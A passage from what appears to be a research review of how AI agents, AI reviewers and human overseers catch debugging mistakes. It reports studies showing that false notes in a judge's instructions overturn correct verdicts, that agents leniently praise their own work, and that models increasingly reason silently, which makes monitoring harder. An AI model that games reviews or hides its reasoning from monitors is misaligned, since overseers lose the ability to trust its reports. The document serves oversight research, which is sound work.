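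The second line has the strongest support. In the hidden-fault study, models judged evidence far more accurately when they were given each hypothesis's predictions. It is less clear whether an agent can write reliable predictions itself, and a wrong prediction could make it discard the true cause. Agents can at least follow the format. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes an early system in which a model wrote a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, and judged the hypothesis only after real software had returned the result. The model could also leave the hypothesis undecided.

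Writing the prediction first should also make it harder for the shop agent to explain the log entry away as a side effect of the rounding, because it would already have written that a wrong total at that point counts against rounding. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared predictions written before a test with explanations written after it.

For the last line, the agent should name a specific observation and use the user's request as its standard. Otherwise it could check its work against its own incomplete plan, as Claude Fable 5 did.

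An agent could fill in the form whenever a fix fails or progress stalls, and again before it reports a conclusion. Only the response to stalled progress has direct support, since removing it lowered the score of Luo and colleagues' system by five to seven percentage points in the software test. Filling in the form at every step would take more computation and give the agent more chances to abandon a correct hypothesis.

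Nobody has tested the four lines together. The agent would also fill them in during the same conversation that produced its hypothesis, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work too leniently in that setting.

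## Review by a separate model

A developer can avoid that leniency by handing the review to a new session of the same model or to a different model. The reviewer can read the whole run, or only the user's request and the raw evidence, such as files, logs and test results. In the table, "authorship" means that the conversation presents the work as the reviewer's own.

| Choice | What it removes | What remains or is lost |
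|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh context | Authorship | The reviewer has the same training, and so the same gaps in knowledge |
| Different model | Authorship and part of the shared training | The reviewer may be weaker, or not know tools that the agent used correctly |
| Reviewer reads the whole run | Authorship | The agent's argument is still there, and a long run is expensive to read |
| Reviewer reads only the request and raw evidence | Authorship and the earlier argument | The reviewer doesn't know why the agent made its choices |

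### The same model in a fresh context

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model planted five errors in each piece. It then looked for errors under four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error.

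| Reviewing session | What the reviewer reads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New | The original request and the work | 23.8% |
| Same, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The new session that read only the work clearly beat the second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear lead over the single review too, but it had tested only the first of three runs. Song later excluded one same-session run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

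Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a new context when models rated patches. The origin of the errors may explain the difference. Song's model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no argument for them and starting a new context removed little. The shop agent's notes contain arguments for its mistake, so it might benefit more from a new context.

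### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to models from other companies. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than the fresh Claude session. But the two models found partly different errors. One review by each found a combined 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 64. The two models would have found about 96 together if their findings had been independent.

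GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors for which Song could compare the pairs, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it relied partly on matching Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker and cheaper Google model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. It scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it. A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other models to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of those, the reviewer wrongly reported that a tool or feature did not exist. Such a reviewer could lead the shop agent to remove a working library call.

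*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for changing the model. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. In its set-up, one model keeps attempting a problem until a second model accepts the answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's usual accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

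Models gained least from checking their own answers and generally most from a checker in another model family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Part of this difference may arise because a strong model checking other families' answers often sees the work of weaker models, which contains more errors to catch.

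### Errors that models share

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. When a model judges another model's answer and makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

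Adding more reviewers therefore helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as this number of independent votes:

Equivalent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is positive, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, however many reviewers a developer adds. Three studies give an idea of how large ρ is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined estimation questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, mainly had models judge how two sentences relate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had them choose the better of two responses.

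| Reviewers | Task | Average correlation | Equivalent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | Estimation | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 9 models from 7 families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 5 smaller open models, 2 prompts each | Better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 6 leading models and 5 smaller open ones | Better response | 0.19 | 3.8 |

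In the estimation study, the errors of different small models correlated at 0.59, so switching models removed more of the shared error than asking the same model again. Different models' errors can be more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters.

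Independent reviewers help only if they are competent. A majority vote of the 11 mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, but a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3%. In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the nine-model panel. On one set of sentence pairs, the nine models were right only 91% of the time even when they all agreed. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

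Agreement between an agent and its reviewer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each finds the right cause 70% of the time and there are three wrong candidates. If they err independently and pick among the wrong candidates at random, a cause they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56 and they pick the same wrong candidate 60% of the time when both are wrong, a cause they agree on is right only 83% of the time. These figures come from different tasks, so the result is only illustrative.

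### A false note in the judge's instructions

A reviewer with tools can check the agent's account, but it may follow someone else's verdict over its own findings. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), using four models to judge agents' work. The judges could read the whole run, execute code, query databases and inspect files. The tasks included database changes, software repair and web research.

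Each judge first examined a run three times to decide whether the agent had met all the requirements, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then told the judge, in an added note, that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict, and had the judge examine the run three more times. The false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

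In one run, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the run after reading the note. The judge could not have known that the note was false, and an expert's opinion normally deserves some weight. But its direct check of the result should have counted for more than an opinion given without reasons.

Three models, one of which (Claude Opus 4.7) was also among the judges, compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note and sorted the failures into three kinds:

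- Over-trust: the judge investigates much as before, reaches the correct conclusion and then reverses it to match the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invents evidence, or a requirement outside the task, to justify the new verdict.
- Under-investigation: the judge searches less and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. The two open models' failures were spread across all three kinds. The Claude judges were slightly more likely to change a correct verdict when they took more steps. The extra steps didn't protect them from this error, but may not have caused it, since difficult runs may need more steps.

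Notes worded as a claim that there was a fault had far more effect on the judge than notes worded as a request to check for it. Notes that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most effect, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least, though their effect was still substantial.

The effect was about half as large when the claim appeared as a message within the run instead of in the judge's instructions. A reviewer that reads the shop agent's whole run could therefore be swayed by the line "Root cause: rounding in invoice.py", though probably less than by a note in its own instructions. Brown and colleagues did not compare reviewers that read the whole run with reviewers that saw only the evidence. The closest comparison is the replay by Gogleva and colleagues, in which Claude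 Opus 4.6 diagnosed faults no better from a neutral record than in its live sessions.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
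| Second pass that overturns "fail" verdicts without a specific fault | 16% | 29% |

The notes always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so they were right whenever that verdict was wrong and could correct it. A warning against earlier reviews made the judge ignore true notes as well as false ones. By these figures, the warning raises accuracy only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time on its own. The warning may also work less well in practice, because the researchers knew what kind of misleading text to warn about.

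### Agents that discuss their answers

Several agents can also discuss a problem and revise their answers. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) studied groups of three copies of the same model diagnosing diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent first answered alone. In each of five further rounds, it saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then gave new probabilities.

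If agents only averaged their opinions, no probability could leave the range of the starting values. But in one run with Meta's Llama 3.1, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling the agent towards it:

New x = x + α × (y − x) + β × (b − x)

Here x is the agent's current probability, y is its neighbour's and b is the anchor. Suppose x is 0.60, y is 0.50 and b is 0.90. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.34, the new probability is 0.60 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.68, which is higher than either agent's previous probability.

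To test the idea, they fitted the formula to two runs of a case and predicted the changes in a third. It explained 44% of the variation for Llama, while two simpler formulas explained about 5%. It did no better than the simpler formulas for Qwen3, and much worse for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. There is only weak evidence that Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b kept being drawn back to their initial beliefs. Their estimated anchors were close to their first answers, but plain averaging predicted their changes just as well.

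The researchers inferred the anchor from the agents' answers rather than observing it inside the models. Agents would also become more confident than any of them had been at the start if they counted each other's agreement as new evidence. Llama's final group answer was right in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models, so its rising confidence was not a sign of accuracy. A developer should not treat agreement within such a group as three independent opinions.

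### Overseers and assigned challengers

A critic can also repeat an agent's mistake if it starts from the same premise. *Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term Narrative Lock-in for an agent's tendency to mistake a fluent, consistent explanation for established fact. The explanation becomes part of the agent's record of the task and shapes what the agent does next. For example, if the shop agent asks a critic whether its rounding fix is complete, the critic will probably look for gaps in the fix without questioning whether rounding is the cause.

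The paper's remedy, Nexus, keeps oversight outside the agent. An Observer logs what the agent does, a WorldMap stores the state of the task, and a Mentor intervenes when the agent's claims don't match the evidence. The researchers tried to trigger lock-in in eight kinds of task with four models. They report reproducing it and finding that Nexus can help agents recover, but call these results preliminary. Because the experiments were designed to trigger lock-in, they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. An overseer that is itself a language model could also notice a mismatch and still accept the agent's claims, as the Claude judges did with the false notes.

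Another approach is to give a model the job of disagreeing. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one model plays five doctors. The first ranks the possible diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third, Dr. Challenger, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks for consistency.

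The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult published cases, in which it had to request each finding. With OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone, and the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for most of the other models, but not for o3.

These comparisons add all five roles at once, so they don't show what the challenger contributed. In the cases the researchers inspected, the system often looked for contrary evidence and changed course where o3 alone kept to its first impression. In their main example, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer, and o3 alone attributed the illness to an antibiotic. The system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, but it did so because Dr. Hypothesis, the role that ranks diagnoses, had suggested a possible toxin in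 the first round.

An assigned challenger objects because its instructions require it to, so its objection is not evidence that the conclusion is wrong. The challenger is useful for the test it proposes. When one model plays every role, each role also has the same gaps in knowledge. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) goes further and uses a single prompt to simulate a diagnosis's advocate, its sceptic and the judge who decides between them. The three roles still share the same training and are still exposed to the earlier argument.

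### Separating the builder from the evaluator

Anthropic describes a practical version of this separation for coding agents that work for several hours. An engineer there found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so the engineer had a separate agent judge it. The engineer reports that this alone did not remove the leniency, but that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

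At first, the evaluator found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. The evaluator also used the application through a browser instead of only reading the code. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one stage, so that the builder could not adjust the standard afterwards to fit its results.

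In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program in which the game did not work, while the full system's game worked. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. It also included a planning agent that wrote a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator helped. With a newer model, Anthropic replaced the review of every stage with a single review at the end. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone.

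### What to withhold and how to settle disagreements

The evidence supports giving the reviewer the user's request, the original and current files, and the raw logs and test results. The reviewer should also be able to run tests. At first, it should not see the agent's hypothesis, summaries or any earlier verdict. The review can't be completely blind, because the changes to invoice.py reveal what the agent suspected. The reviewer needs the request to tell whether the work does what the user wanted, and withholding it had no clear benefit in Song's experiments.

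The reviewer should write down its own candidate causes, and what each one predicts, before it gets the agent's conclusion. It then needs a record of what the agent tried and why, so that it doesn't recommend a fix that has already failed. The developer can pass on the hypothesis as a request, such as "Check whether rounding is the cause", because a request to check swayed judges much less than an assertion did. None of these studies tested this sequence, which is inferred from how false notes affected AI judges and how earlier diagnoses affected pathologists.

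If the agent and the reviewer disagree, they should run a test that would give different results depending on which of them is right. A third model's vote is a poor way to decide because that model may share either one's error, and further argument is risky because models often give up correct answers when someone objects. For example, if the agent blames rounding and the reviewer blames a discount rule, they can log the total that reaches invoice.py for one overcharged customer. As in the form for self-review, they should write down the result they expect from each cause before running the test. If they disagree about what to expect from rounding, they need to settle that first.

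Ordinary software can then compare the result with the predictions. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) used a similar safeguard. The researchers fixed the scoring rules in advance, and a script applied them. The script marked 29 of 41 predictions about year-long simulations as failed, and the paper reports all the failures.

The same test is worth running when the agent and reviewer agree but a mistake would have serious consequences, because both may have made the same error. If no practical test can separate the remaining causes, the agent should report them all as unresolved instead of choosing the one with the most votes.

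## Human oversight of long agent runs

When a disagreement stays unresolved or a proposed change could do damage, a person often has to decide what to do. That person will probably read the agent's summary first, and so start from its conclusion. The closest evidence on how to avoid this comes from studies of people who received AI advice on single decisions.

### Whether the doctor or the AI judges first

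*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Seventy US doctors spent an hour on up to six written cases, helped by a version of GPT-4 instructed to diagnose each case itself and then compare its view with the doctor's. One group could read the AI's opinion before answering. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

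| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, after the AI's opinion | 108 | 85% |
| Doctor, revising after the AI's opinion | 146 | 82% |
| The same doctors before revising | 146 | 75% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6). The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reports that the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

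This doesn't mean it is safer to show the AI's opinion first. The AI scored higher than the doctors did without it, so anything that made them more willing to adopt its answer would have raised their average score. An overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and the averages don't show which order works better when the AI is wrong.

The AI's answers also shifted towards the doctors'. The AI was told to analyse each case independently, but in the second group the doctor's answers were already in its context. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. The sample was small and the researchers planned this comparison only after reading the transcripts, but the gap is very large. Doctors in the second group therefore weren't getting a blind second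 opinion, and the trial had no group in which the doctor and the AI each judged the case without seeing the other's answer.

A follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published cases. When the prompt included an expert's list of diagnoses, the models' own lists contained the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list always included the correct diagnosis. A list without it lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

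An overseer can therefore bias a review as easily as an agent can. If someone asks a model to review an outage and mentions that they suspect the database, the model's agreement is weaker evidence that the database is at fault. They should ask for the model's view before sharing their own, or at least say how unsure they are.

### Cognitive forcing for people who use AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine, to AI assistance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

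When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and followed the AI 64% of the time. People using the forcing designs were right 27% of the time and followed the AI 48% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no particular support to answering first over waiting.

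Across all questions, people were correct about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. So forcing lost some correct answers, as second looks do in medicine. At these rates, forcing would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, or if its errors did more harm than needless doubt.

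Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. The paper also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An overseer may not check an agent's investigation if checking it means redoing all of it.

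*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to agent oversight. In it, 214 people received an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another said what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants, the result reversed, and looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. These results are too inconsistent to support recommending either kind of question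 to overseers.

Forcing also takes more time, and people tend to like it less. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a similar comparison among people reading medical images. Those who judged before seeing the AI's advice rated its effect on their speed lower (2.5 on average) than those who saw it immediately (4.2). Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but these did no better at preventing overreliance. An organization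 that chooses its review procedure based on what reviewers like could easily choose a weak one.

Even a good review procedure may become less effective over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have checked less carefully as the number of scans each radiologist read nearly doubled. An organization overseeing agents could distinguish justified trust from less careful checking by occasionally giving reviewers a run with a known wrong conclusion and seeing whether they catch it. No trial has tested this on agents.

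### Why visible reasoning is an incomplete guide

Reading an agent's reasoning to find where it went wrong is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026 it reported in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

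One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take the student about six minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve, though it calls its measures imperfect.

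A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without notes can presumably also settle on the cause of a fault without writing down why. Its written reasoning may therefore not show how it reached a decision, even if it isn't hiding anything. The agent may have weighed a contrary log entry that it never mentions, and a paragraph that does discuss the entry may have had no effect on the decision. The agent can also keep writing out reasoning long after it has made its choice.

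The overseer can still use the agent's reasoning to find claims to check, but should judge the conclusion by what the agent did and what its tools returned. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence.

### What the overseer should see first and last

Suppose a hotel-booking site goes down, and an agent has to find the cause and propose a fix. At step 6, it sees the database refusing new connections and writes that the connection limit is too low. At step 9, it rules out the login service because that service's status page shows no fault. At step 20, it opens the web server's log and finds that requests were timing out three minutes before the database refused its first connection. If the limit were the cause, the refusals should have come first. The agent writes that the clocks on the two machines probably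 differ, but doesn't check them.

At step 40, the context is full, and the summary that replaces it keeps the diagnosis but leaves out the log entry. At step 60, the agent proposes raising the limit and restarting the database.

In fact, the login service has stopped responding. Each request holds a database connection open while it waits for the service, and eventually the site runs out of connections. A restart would bring the site back for an hour or so, which would make the diagnosis look right. Restarting would also erase the list of open connections, the best record of what the requests were waiting for.

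An overseer who reads the agent's proposal first may consider only how high the new limit should be, and not whether the limit should change at all. The order below is meant to prevent that. No trial has tested it on agent runs, so the last column gives the nearest evidence from elsewhere.

| Order | What the overseer sees | In the outage | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Find out why the site went down and propose a fix | An agent that checked its work against its own faulty list missed the gaps |
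| 2 | Raw evidence, selected by a fixed rule | Every error from every machine in the first ten minutes, in order of time | Earlier diagnoses swayed pathologists |
| 3 | All causes the agent considered, with the tests of each but no verdicts | Connection limit, login service (status page only) | Medical students often listed the right diagnosis and then rejected it |
| 4 | The agent's summary and proposed change | Raise the limit and restart the database | Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs |

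After reading the second item, the overseer should write down the most likely cause, even if it is only a rough guess. In this case, the errors, listed in time order, already show that the timeouts came before the refusals. The third item then shows that the agent ruled out the login service based on a status page. That list of causes should also include the agent's preferred one, but not mark it as preferred, because leaving it out would reveal the agent's preference.

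The agent should not select which raw evidence a person reviews, since it would probably omit an entry it had attributed to a faulty clock. But a person can't read everything. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes a researcher who says agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. A fixed rule, such as selecting all errors within a set period, is crude but doesn't depend on the agent's hypothesis. A separate reviewing model could search further, as long as it hasn't read the agent's conclusion.

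Like structured reflection, this procedure doesn't supply missing knowledge. An overseer who doesn't know that waiting requests can use up a database's connections may still approve the restart, unless the material includes the result to expect from each possible cause.

### When to call for a review

The overseer also needs to be called at the right moment. The table applies four possible triggers to the outage, with an assumed 11 minutes per review. That is roughly how long the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took on a written case.

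| Trigger | First review after the contrary log | Steps taken in between | What the review could catch | Reviewer's time by step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 steps | Step 25 | 5 | The log entry, if the reviewer reads the raw evidence | 22 minutes |
| Context summary or handover | Step 40 | 20 | The entry's absence from the summary | 11 minutes |
| Irreversible action | Step 60 | 40 | The restart, before it erases evidence | 11 minutes |
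| Unexplained contrary result | Step 20 | 0 | The untested claim about the clocks | 11 minutes, plus false alarms |

Reviews at fixed intervals are simple, and they still happen when the agent misjudges its own work. On average, a result that contradicts an earlier conclusion waits half an interval for review, so halving the interval halves the delay but doubles the time spent reviewing. Reviewing a 1,000-step run every 25 steps would take a person more than seven hours, most of it spent on work with nothing wrong. Reviewers might get tired and start approving whatever they see.

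A good time for a person to review a run is when the agent's context is compacted into a summary, because the evidence may be about to leave the context. But the OpenAI models studied by Salle and colleagues went through 15 to 28 compactions per run, so reviewing every summary would take about three to five hours per run. Software could first compare each summary with a list of contrary results and call a person only if one is missing. Checking that every entry in the summary has a source would not reveal a missing result.

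A review before an irreversible action prevents the most harm per interruption, but it comes after the agent has pursued the wrong cause for 40 more steps. Whether the review happens also depends on how the organization defines "irreversible". A rule that covers deletions and payments might allow the restart without review, since engineers restart servers all the time and few think of this as destroying evidence.

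The contrary-result trigger is the earliest, but someone or something has to notice the contradiction. The agent treats the log entry as explained, so it won't ask for help. If the agent records its predictions before each test, as in the self-review form, software can flag a mismatch. An explanation for the mismatch should count only once the agent has tested it. Here, the agent could compare the two clocks with one command, and the software would call a person only after the agent found that they agree. Without that check, if 5% of the 60 results looked contrary by chance, the overseer would get three false alarms and lose another 33 minutes.

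For a run like this one, it would be sensible to require approval before the restart, call a person when a contradiction remains after a quick test, and have software do the first check of summaries. No trial has compared these triggers on agents, so this is a judgement based on one invented case. A few reviews at fixed intervals would also be useful. If the agent had never opened the web server's log, it would have found no contrary result, and its summaries could not have omitted one. Only a scheduled review could then have caught the mistake before step 60.
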